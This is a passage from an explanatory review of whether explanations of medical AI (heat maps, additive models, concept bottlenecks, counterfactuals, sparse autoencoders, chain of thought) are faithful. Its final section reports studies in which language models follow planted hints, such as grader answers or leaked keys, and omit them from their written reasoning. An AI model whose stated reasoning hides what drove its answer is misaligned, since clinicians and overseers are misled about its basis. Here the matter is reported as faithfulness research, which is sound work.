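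None of the eight datasets was clinical, and the image experiments treated each pixel as a separate input, so they are weak evidence about something as large as a mark in the corner of a film. The theorem also has exceptions. For example, all these methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. But *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution can fail even for very simple functions when inputs are correlated, as breathing rate and oxygen often are. It proposes scoring groups of inputs together.

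Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out, then running the model many times on altered inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's sensitivity to a watermark covering ten pixels over 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly. The engineer who painted out the corner mark used a simple version of this method.

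### Scrambling the network

A heat map could fail more completely than this if it didn't depend on the network at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back, and made a new heat map at each stage. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so a faithful heat map should change.

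Grad-CAM's heat maps changed when parts of the network were randomized, and so did maps of the plain gradient. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same pictures no matter how much of the network was random. The tiger cat's stripes are in the photograph, so a method can draw them without any information about why the network chose its label. Adebayo and colleagues point out that these pictures closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training.

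In their second test, they shuffled the labels before training. The network could only memorise the training images, and it did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape had determined the label.

People can't reliably spot such failures by looking. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of scrambling, even though the map's correlation with the original had dropped to about zero when the researchers took into account whether each pixel counted for or against the label.

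*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the scrambling tests depend on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the tests as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be uninformative. For example, Grad-CAM passes but can still colour haze that had no effect on the score.

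### Heat maps and radiologists' outlines

Another common test compares heat maps with the places where radiologists see disease. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) tested seven heat-map methods on ten findings, such as fluid around the lung. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference, and three others marked the same films independently to show how closely experts agree. The researchers scored a hit if a heat map's brightest point fell inside the reference outline, and counted only films in which the network had correctly detected the finding.

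Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but its hit rate was on average 29.4% lower than the radiologists'. It did worst on findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, very well (0.969 on the scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the heat map's brightest point was on the device in only 36% of films.

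Grad-CAM has also done badly on three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM maps. Only 37 marked the right slice of the scan, and none marked the core of the lesion. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that bigger networks don't reliably solve the problem.

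These tests measure whether heat maps are plausible but can't establish whether they are faithful. If a network relies on the mark in the corner of the film, a faithful heat map will miss the radiologists' outline every time. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a misplaced bright spot comes from the heat-map method or the network. The network that detected support devices so well may have used something else that tends to appear on the same films, or it may have used the devices while Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong place.

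### Covering parts of the image

A more direct test is to alter the regions that a heat map marks and see how the model's score changes. A deletion test covers the heat map's brightest regions first, and the score should drop quickly if the map is faithful. An insertion test starts with a blurred image and restores those regions first, in which case a faithful map should make the score rise quickly.

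Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, used both tests on networks that classify brain tumours in MRI scans. They added a training objective meant to keep Grad-CAM's maps consistent when the image is transformed. The maps then agreed better with the tumour's location but did not clearly become more faithful. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, while the deletion score, for which lower is better, worsened from 0.36 to 0.41. A third measure stayed at 0.57. A radiologist would probably have preferred the new maps, but there was little reason to think they showed the network's basis any better.

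The results also depend on how the researchers cover a region. A black square on an X-ray is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the score may drop because the image is unfamiliar, even if the hidden region was unimportant. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI, lists other choices that can affect the results, including the size of the covered patches and whether researchers track the score for the predicted diagnosis or the correct one.

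*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) uses three tests to examine vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in words. Two tests compare heat maps with radiologists' markings, and one of these checks whether the maps overlap the markings better than they overlap boxes that the researchers shifted or placed at random. The third test hides 256 patches of the film one at a time and checks whether the patches that are bright on the heat map affect the output most. Every vision-language model failed at least one test, while the classifiers trained specifically on chest X-rays passed all three.

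This is the best recent evidence for heat maps, and it applies to the older kind of system. It shows that for those classifiers, bright patches tend to matter more than dark ones. The heat map for any particular film could still be wrong, and a doctor who asks a vision-language model about an X-ray has less reason to rely on a heat map that comes with the answer.

Methods can also give different results without any of them being wrong. Suppose a network gives a film 0.90 for pneumonia if it contains haze, a corner mark or both, and 0.10 if it contains neither. On a film with both, covering either one leaves the score at 0.90 because the other is still there, so a method that covers one region at a time gives both an importance of zero. SHAP gives each 0.40. Neither result directly shows that either cue alone would have been enough. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a published case in which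 SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave different scores for the same model, and the researchers could not say which was right.

### How heat maps exposed shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers

Despite these weaknesses, heat maps have helped researchers find serious faults. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease accurately from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks relied on. The 408 positive films came mostly from figures in scientific publications and from websites, while the 112,120 negative films came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources would therefore predict the label.

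Ordinary testing gave the first sign of a problem. The networks scored about 0.99 on new films from the sources they had trained on, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on films from elsewhere. The gap appeared even when the researchers trained them on positive and negative films from the same region of Spain.

DeGrave and colleagues then used heat maps to see where the cause might lie, making them with a relative of Integrated Gradients instead of Grad-CAM. Some of the bright areas were in the lungs, where one would expect them. Others were at the edges of the film, on the diaphragm, or on the letters that radiographers place to mark the patient's left or right side. These letters differed in style between the two sources. In one positive film, the diaphragm was the only bright region.

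The researchers also swapped the letters between one positive and one negative film. For the negative film, the network's probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to roughly 50%. For the positive film, it fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so other cues in that film were enough to keep the probability high. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and very few changed the output as much as the letters did.

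They also tested the shoulders, which were often bright and tended to be higher in the positive films. Moving the shoulders of a negative film to the top corners raised the probability from about 1 in 76,000 to just under 1%, a large relative increase that would not have changed this patient's diagnosis. A heat map alone could not have shown how much either cue mattered.

The swaps were also necessary for a theoretical reason. DeGrave and colleagues chose their heat map method partly because of proofs that it gives importance to important pixels and none to unimportant ones. But the method is complete and linear, so under the assumptions of Bilodeau and colleagues, it isn't guaranteed to show correctly how the output would respond to a change in the film. The swaps tested that response directly by changing the film.

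The study also complicates the Validation View, the view that enough testing makes explanations unnecessary. Testing in new hospitals did reveal a problem, but DeGrave and colleagues found that some shortcuts, such as the patient's position, also work in other hospitals. A network could therefore pass the external test by relying on them. The researchers conclude that developers should use explanation methods before putting a model into clinical use.

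### Many films and one film

The COVID-19 study succeeded because the researchers compared many films. Suppose a hospital's engineers review heat maps of 200 films that a network scored as positive and 200 that it scored as negative. They find the corner mark bright in 70 of the positives but only 4 of the negatives. Occasional misplaced colours would not produce that pattern. The engineers could check that the pattern disappears when they scramble the network's weights, then paint out the mark on a sample of films and measure the change in score. The heat maps only need to raise the suspicion that the network uses the mark, because the experiment will confirm or dismiss it.

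A radiologist can learn less from one patient's heat map. If the map colours the haze in the seventy-year-old woman's lung, the network may have used the haze. The colour may also be in the wrong place, and the network may have used the edge of the diaphragm below the haze or the corner mark. Colour in an odd place doesn't prove that the network is at fault either. In the study by Saporta and colleagues, the brightest point missed the support devices in 64% of the films where the network was right about them, so a doctor who rejected results with odd heat maps would have rejected most of those correct results.

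Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that the researchers drew the same conclusion about single cases, considering heat maps "not yet reliable enough" to validate individual clinical decisions. Even so, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) found in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* that explanations of this type often improve clinicians' opinion of the AI, though their effect on clinicians' decisions is less clear.

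To find out what the score for this woman's film depended on, someone would have to run the network on altered copies of it, as the engineer did. Software could do this routinely, hiding each region in turn and showing the radiologist how the score changes. This would be better evidence than a coloured overlay, but the radiologist still wouldn't know which feature of the haze affected the score, which a student would need to know to learn something new from the network.

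## Can a clinical model's internal workings be made readable?

A heat map leaves the radiologist to guess which feature of the haze affected the score. Developers can avoid this guesswork by building a readable model from the start. If the task needs a neural network, they can design it to base its answer on named clinical signs. Researchers can also study a finished network by generating images that change its answer, or by splitting its internal activity into parts that may be simple enough to name.

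### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several types of model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate system consisted of rules that people could read, and according to one of them, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

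The rule matched the records because hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home patients who needed that care to survive.

The researchers were sure that the neural networks had picked up the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. They therefore chose logistic regression, a simpler method with one readable weight per input. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, tell this story and then return to the pneumonia records with a newer type of readable model:

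g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and g converts it to log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one input, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs. The software first fits the curves, then searches for pairs of inputs whose joint effect the curves don't capture. For pneumonia, it kept 10 of 1,035 possible pairs.

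A doctor can work out a patient's risk by reading one value off each graph and adding these values to a baseline. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5 °C adds about 1. If every other term is zero, the total is −0.85, or a 30% risk. The graphs are the whole model, so they explain it faithfully. Unlike SHAP scores, they can also show how two inputs, such as age and oxygen, combine.

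The new model also scored asthma as lowering the risk of death, and anyone looking at the graph could see it. An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw its graph so that asthma raises the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, nobody had noticed the chest pain problem in the 1990s because the old system had no rule about it.

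### A faithful explanation of false medicine

The asthma graph correctly shows what the model's output depends on, but a student who took it as medical knowledge would wrongly conclude that asthma protects people with pneumonia. The model predicts who dies given the care hospitals actually provided. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know whether that patient would die without that care, which the records can't show directly. Caruana and colleagues warn against interpreting the graphs causally, because the models are "still based on correlation".

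Doctors caught the asthma error because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. Other graphs are harder to judge. The predicted risk is lower for patients whose blood urea, a sign of kidney function, was never measured, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well. Predicted risk also jumps at age 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect changes in activity or health insurance after retirement. The second might mean that doctors treat the very old differently, or it might be an accident of the data. Neither students nor the researchers can tell which explanation is right from the graph alone, and the researchers say these questions need further analysis.

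Deleting a bad term such as asthma and retraining the model may not remove the pattern, because related inputs such as wheezing could take over part of asthma's effect. Caruana and colleagues note that adding or removing an input can change the graphs.

Very large models are also hard to read in practice. The same researchers built one with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They explained individual predictions by showing the six terms that raised the patient's risk most. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the top four terms all counted earlier hospital stays. This explanation is faithful to the model and could help a hospital plan, but a doctor would learn very little from it about the patient's illness.

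### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Rudin argues that developers who explain an opaque model usually assume that replacing it with a readable one would reduce accuracy. She argues that this assumption is often wrong when the inputs are already meaningful, like age or blood pressure. Many different models may predict about equally well from the same data, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be readable.

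The results on the pneumonia records support her view. The additive model with pairs scored 0.858, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.849 for another opaque method. For hospital readmission, it practically tied with the best opaque method (0.7833 against 0.7835). The comparison did not include a neural network, but the networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data. That margin would put them at about 0.86, roughly the same as the readable model.

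Simple models have done less well on other data. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) introduced pairwise interactions in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* because additive models without them had been significantly less accurate than complex models in earlier studies. Even if a readable model exists, as Rudin expects, finding it can take more work than training an opaque one.

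For risk scores based on patient records, it seems reasonable to ask developers to try a readable model first and publish the comparison. X-rays need a different approach because the brightness of a single pixel has no fixed medical meaning. The same pixel may show lung in one patient and rib in the next, so a graph for each pixel would be useless. A readable model of an image needs to use features larger than a pixel.

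### Diagnosis through named signs

A concept bottleneck model has to score an image for clinical signs before it can give a result. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one to grade arthritis, using a collection of 36,369 knee X-rays. The first part of the network, g, takes the film x and scores ten signs, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second part, f, receives only those ten scores and predicts the severity ŷ:

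ŷ = f(g(x))

Training needs films for which radiologists have recorded both the signs and the severity. Developers can train the two parts separately or together. Joint training minimises the error in the severity plus λ times the error in the signs. If λ is small, the network can end up predicting the signs less accurately when that helps it predict the severity.

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy in this case. On a four-level scale, the typical error was 0.418 for the jointly trained model and 0.441 for an ordinary network. If the model has scored an artefact as a bone spur, a radiologist can also correct that score, and f then calculates a new grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy improved substantially.

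Knee arthritis suits this method unusually well because radiologists use these same signs to grade it. The researchers also tested the method on identifying bird species from features such as wing colour. The ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the birds, and the bottleneck models misidentified between 19.9% and 24.3%. Accuracy could fall similarly for a diagnosis that depends on signs nobody has listed.

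The step from signs to diagnosis can also depend on correlation alone, as the asthma rule did. In an example from Koh and colleagues, a model could use swelling to predict the severity of arthritis even if the swelling does not cause it.

### What leaks through the scores

A display such as "bone spurs 0.8, joint narrowing 0.6, severe arthritis" looks like a radiologist's reasoning. It is a faithful explanation only if the scores carry no information beyond the signs they are named after. Researchers call any extra information "leakage".

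Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, used handwritten digits to show that concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. Their network scored each image for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and a second network used the two scores to decide whether the digit was odd or even. The researchers had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct answer for both concepts was always no. If the scores had carried only those answers, the second network would have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

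It could do this because the scores were probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. A 9 may look slightly more like a 4 than a 0 does and so get a slightly higher score for 4, and those small differences contain information about the digit's shape. The first network had finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so it was not trained to pass on this information.

Leakage gets worse if the list of signs is incomplete. In another of their experiments, the correct answer depended on three independent signs, but the model had scores for only two. A network given the true values of those two signs reached 0.875 on the scale where 1 is perfect. The bottleneck model reached 0.999, which was possible only because its two scores also carried information about the missing sign.

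*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes how leakage could affect a cancer patient's treatment. A model recommends treatment from a biopsy, using signs such as the tumour's grade, which measures how aggressive it looks under the microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the signs covers. Leakage can occur if the model learns during training to encode clues about spread in the grade score. A pathologist who corrects a wrong grade would then also erase those clues, and the recommendation could change for a reason unrelated to the grade.

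Researchers can measure leakage by comparing the model's score for a sign with the sign's true value. *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses this formula for sign i:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] ÷ H(y))

Here ĉᵢ is the model's score, cᵢ is the true value and y is the diagnosis. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the initial uncertainty about the diagnosis. The result is above zero if the score gives more information about the diagnosis than the sign itself does.

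A low leakage value doesn't prove that the model uses the signs. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an ordinary bottleneck had a leakage of 0.052 and a different design only 0.002. But the second design predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts, so its concept scores didn't need to carry extra information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a test that doesn't depend on the leakage formula. It shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so the labels no longer match the images, and retrains the model. A model that predicts through the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance.

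The simplest remedy is to train the two parts separately and round every score to yes or no before f receives it. Parisini and colleagues hold that such a model can't leak, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even yes-or-no answers can reveal a surprising amount if there are enough of them. Rounding can also reduce accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that some models send extra information around the bottleneck and can become substantially less accurate when confined to the named concepts. The less accurate version may still be better for a student, because she can trust that the diagnosis came from the signs on the screen.

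### Images that change the answer

To make a counterfactual image, a separate generative model redraws a patient's image so that the classifier gives a different answer, while changing as little else as possible. A doctor then compares the pictures and describes what differs, so developers don't have to list the signs in advance.

The largest medical example is an audit of five skin cancer classifiers by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. The classifiers' task was to tell melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless growths that resemble it. Two were smartphone apps for consumers, and the others came from research or imitated the winner of a competition.

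The researchers trained a separate generative model for each classifier on each of two image collections. Training rewarded it for producing realistic pictures that stayed close to the original and got the intended score. It made two versions of every original, one that the classifier scored as benign and one that it scored as malignant. Any change that the generator makes to every picture will appear in both versions, so comparing them helps avoid mistaking that change for one that affects the classifier's score. The researchers also modified an existing method so that the generator would alter only features that affected the score.

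Two dermatologists then independently examined thousands of these pairs in random order, without knowing which version was which. They chose the picture that looked more like melanoma and listed every difference in their own words.

Many of the differences that changed the classifiers' scores were signs that dermatologists also use. Darker pigment in the growth was the most frequent difference for all five classifiers, and it nearly always pushed the score towards malignant, as it would for a dermatologist. Some classifiers also responded to irregular networks of pigment, to several colours in one growth, or to a bluish-white film that doctors regard as a specific sign of melanoma.

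Other differences lay outside the growth. In close-up images taken with a dermatologist's magnifier, hair on the surrounding skin usually went with a benign score. Visible skin grooves pushed two classifiers' scores towards benign, and one of these classifiers misclassified a harmless growth as melanoma partly because the grooves were missing. A pinker picture made one classifier's score more benign and another's more malignant. In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin pushed scores towards malignant. This could harm patients with dark skin, but the researchers could not tell whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to lighting, because the generator changes both in similar ways.

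A heat map would probably not have shown most of this, because pigment, colour and texture overlap in the same part of the image, and a pink tint covers all of it.

DeGrave and colleagues checked the finding about pinkness without using the generator. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 magnified images and ran the classifiers again. The scores moved in the directions the counterfactuals had suggested, by as much as 0.17. The researchers couldn't test most of the other findings this way, because no reliable method exists for adding, say, an irregular pigment network without changing anything else.

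The audit has other limits. A feature may appear often in the pairs because the classifier depends on it heavily, because many images contain it, or because the generator can produce it easily. The dermatologists could report only what they noticed and had words for, so they might have missed a pattern peculiar to the classifier. The classifiers were also poor sources for clinicians to learn from, since none performed satisfactorily on a collection of images separate from all their training data.

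Researchers have since made counterfactuals for other specialties, but don't always test whether they are faithful. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes counterfactual retinal images that experts viewed as realistic. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* checked its altered images of tumour tissue with three other classifiers, whose scores moved in the same direction. This suggests the changes affected something the classifiers have in common. But if one classifier relied on a shortcut that the others ignored, a counterfactual faithful to that classifier would fail the check. Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* applied a similar method to classifiers that had surprised researchers by predicting risk factors for heart disease from retinal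 images.

### Splitting a network's activity into features

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to examine a network's internal activity instead of altering its input. At each layer, the network turns the image or text into a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. These are hard to interpret because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few features from a much longer list, in the hope that each feature will have one meaning, such as the presence of a chest tube.

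*SCALE* (2026), a study of cancer tissue under the microscope, uses the basic form. The original network describes each small piece of tissue with 1,536 numbers, x. The autoencoder converts them into the strengths of 12,288 features, z, and then tries to rebuild the original numbers, x̂, from those features:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise this objective, averaged over many pieces of tissue:

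‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared difference between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones, so it penalises lost information. The second adds up the strengths of all the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Without it, the autoencoder could spread the information over thousands of features, which would be no easier to read than the original numbers. A larger λ leaves fewer features active for each piece of tissue but makes the reconstruction less accurate. Some newer versions drop the second term and keep only the strongest features.

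The autoencoder identifies each feature only by a number. To name a feature, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what those inputs have in common. Because there are thousands of features, researchers usually have an LLM do this.

Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, did this for MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. An LLM labelled almost all of the 16,384 features. The researchers then scored each label by how well an LLM could use it to predict when the feature would be active in new examples. Only 288 labels (1.8%) scored above 0.75, where 1 is perfect, and 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5, the level expected from guessing. The best included labels for chest tubes (0.96), the use of the word "however" in reports (0.93), and calcified or winding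 aortas (0.89). The labelling LLM saw only text, so it may have missed what some features detect in the X-rays.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) studied two image networks using 909,873 images from CT and MRI scans. The study selected the 100 features of each network that responded most consistently to the same organs. Given five descriptions of each feature, another AI model picked the right one for 83 features of one network and 70 of the other. Guessing would get about 20 right for each network.

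They also report that ten features recovered up to 87.8% of a network's performance at recognising anatomy. That percentage overstates the result, because guessing would already recover 55%. The full network scored 0.907 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, so the ten features scored about 0.80 at best. The scans showed normal anatomy and no human expert judged the labels, so the study provides little evidence about whether such features can explain a diagnosis.

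### Why a label needs a causal test

A label based on examples shows only what tends to be present when a feature is active. A feature that responds to X-rays with chest tubes might respond to the tube, to the collapsed lung the tube is treating, or to the portable machine that took the picture. Even if the label is right, the network might not use the feature for its diagnosis. Researchers can test both the label and the feature's role by setting the feature to zero, or making it stronger, while the network runs. If the output doesn't change, the feature probably didn't matter for that case. If the output changes only in what the label describes, the label is probably right.

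Bouzid and colleagues strengthened features with good labels while MAIRA-2 wrote reports on 7,906 X-ray studies, and an LLM judged the changes. Even for the most successful feature, only 11.3% of reports changed solely in the way expected from the label. About 35% of reports didn't change, and most of the remaining changes had little to do with the label. One feature, labelled as notifying someone of the findings by telephone, had scored 0.86, but a doctor who trusted that label would have been badly misled about what the feature does. When the researchers strengthened it, one report gained a small collapsed lung and fluid on the left side, though the original had stated that there was no collapsed lung.

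These failures don't prove that the labels were wrong. The researchers added the feature at every step of the report, and such a crude intervention may disturb much else in the network. They also raise the possibility that the autoencoder didn't separate the features properly.

Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, started by testing the causal effects of features instead of labelling them. They studied three models that write chest X-ray reports. For each layer they examined, they chose the roughly 500 features whose activity differed most between good and bad reports. They then switched off one feature at a time, had the model rewrite 100 reports, and counted four types of error, including false and missed findings.

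In one layer of a model called RadVLM, switching off any of 80 features reduced false findings but increased missed ones. No feature simply turned errors on or off. These features may affect how readily the model reports any finding, rather than represent a particular disease. With only 100 reports per feature, some of the measured effects are probably due to chance.

The researchers then suppressed the features linked to errors and strengthened those linked to good reports. All three models' scores on a combined measure of report quality rose, by a relative 5.4%, 7.2% and 17.0%. But in the 3,314 test reports from RadVLM, the changes recovered 654 missed findings and added 1,112 false ones, and total serious errors rose from 15,379 to 16,014. The main quality score still improved because a recovered finding raises it more than a false one lowers it. On a separate collection of films, the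 same changes reduced total serious errors by 713.

This is good evidence that the features influence what the models write. It is weaker evidence about what the features mean, since a feature can affect the number of errors without matching any idea a radiologist would recognise. The features linked to errors also differed considerably between the three models, so hospitals couldn't use a list made for one model to understand another. Researchers have used similar tests to trace how several features act together inside an LLM, which could help explain how it arrives at a diagnosis.

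Sparse autoencoders have a further problem as a source of medical knowledge, because the LLM that names their features learned its vocabulary from existing medicine. When its label for a feature predicts nothing, as happened with nearly half of those in MAIRA-2, the feature may be a meaningless mixture, or it may respond to something real that doctors have no word for. The label scores low in both cases, so the score can't distinguish them.

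## Does a language model's written reasoning show how it reached its diagnosis?

An LLM gives its reasons in ordinary language, which makes them easier to follow than heat maps or numbered features. Its chain of thought may list a patient's pregnancy, high blood pressure and headache, and conclude that she probably has pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. A doctor can follow every step but can't tell from the text alone whether the diagnosis depended on those facts. To find out, researchers change the question or the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes.

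### How the text can shape an answer and still misreport its cause

When an LLM writes out its reasoning before giving a diagnosis, it uses that text as input along with the doctor's question. The text can hold intermediate results for later steps, like rough paper in an arithmetic exam, and this can make the answers more accurate.

But the doctor's question also stays in the input, and any part of the input can affect what the LLM writes. In an invented example, a referral letter for a breathless man ends with "probable pulmonary embolism", a clot in the lung. The LLM lists his fast pulse, chest pain and recent flight, and concludes that he has a clot. When someone deletes those three words from the letter, the LLM lists his fever, cough and raised white-cell count, and concludes that he has pneumonia. The written steps led to the diagnosis both times, but with the full letter, the referring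 doctor's guess determined which steps the LLM wrote, and the written reasoning doesn't mention that guess.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a real example in arithmetic. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small LLM from Anthropic, to work out a difficult cosine and multiply it by 5, and told it that a person had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model gave 0.8 as the cosine. By tracing the network's activity, the researchers found that the model had got this number by dividing 4 by 5, not by calculating the cosine. The 0.8 did contribute to the final answer. When the researchers suggested a different final answer, the written working changed to fit.

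### The hint test

Researchers can look for such omissions without access to the network, by supplying the hidden cause themselves:

1. Ask an LLM a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to C.
4. Check whether the chain of thought in those cases gives the cue as a reason.

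If 100 answers change to the cued option and 25 of the texts give the professor's opinion as a reason, the faithfulness rate is 25%. The other 75 texts give only medical reasons for answers the LLM probably would not have chosen without the cue.

The cue may not have caused a few of those 75 changes, because an LLM can change its answer when asked the same question twice. Suppose each question has four options, and 10 further answers moved to the two options that were neither the original answer nor the cued one. If random changes are spread evenly across the options, about 5 of the 100 changes to the cued option would have happened without the cue. That leaves 95 changes due to the cue, and a rate of 25 out of 95, or 26%.

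The test covers only the cue that the researchers planted. A text that mentions the professor may still misreport which symptoms mattered.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added cues to prompts, for example by arranging worked examples so that the right answers followed a pattern of positions. The cues changed the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was typically longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation can still omit what influenced the answer.

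### Higher rates in 2026, and doubts about the measurement

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, and collected 10,276 changed answers. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and their size made little difference. The type of hint mattered more:

| Hint | Changed answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
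|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question contains an answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The hints with the lowest rates most resemble those found in clinical work, where a patient's record often contains an earlier diagnosis or a senior colleague's opinion.

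Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and measured 74.8% faithfulness, where Anthropic's researchers had measured 39%. This difference doesn't show that reasoning became much more faithful between 2025 and 2026, because Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the two studies used different judges. A judge is another LLM that classifies each text by whether it relies on the hint. For the professor hint, the rate was 53.9% when the judge assessed whether the answer depended on the professor, but 97.3% under a method that began by searching for words such as "professor" or "expert". A text can mention the professor and then present its conclusion as independent.

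A 2026 post on work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supports this doubt about judges. In *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, an older Claude model judging DeepSeek-R1 gave it a rate close to Anthropic's figure, while a newer one gave it a much higher rate on the same texts. Nobody has established which judge is right, so the absolute percentages are unreliable. Comparisons made with a single judge are more informative.

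The Redwood experiments covered 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 family. Anthropic had stopped relying on such tests because its recent models seemed to hardly use the hints anymore. All 30 models still followed some wrong hints, although newer Claude models did so less often than older ones. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them.

All 30 models were also less likely to acknowledge a hint when it was correct, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap arose because a model sometimes finds the right answer on a second attempt without using the hint, but 19 points remained after the researchers removed questions where this happened. A doctor who types "I suspect lupus" and is right may therefore receive a confident argument for lupus that doesn't mention her suspicion. She could easily mistake it for an independent second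 opinion.

### Which patient facts changed the answer?

Planted hints are artificial, and a doctor usually wants to know which facts about the patient affected the model's answer. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) estimated this for 30 medical licensing exam questions, each describing a patient's visit. A separate LLM listed the facts in each question and wrote new versions, each with one fact removed. The researchers then collected 50 answers to each version from the model being tested.

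They measured a fact's effect by how far its removal shifted the answers:

effect = Σ P′(y) × ln[P′(y) ÷ P(y)]

P(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question, P′(y) is its probability after the removal, and the sum runs over all the answer options. If the model originally chose A 90% of the time and B 10%, and removing the fact produces an even split, the effect is 0.51. If the split only moves to 88% and 12%, the effect is 0.002.

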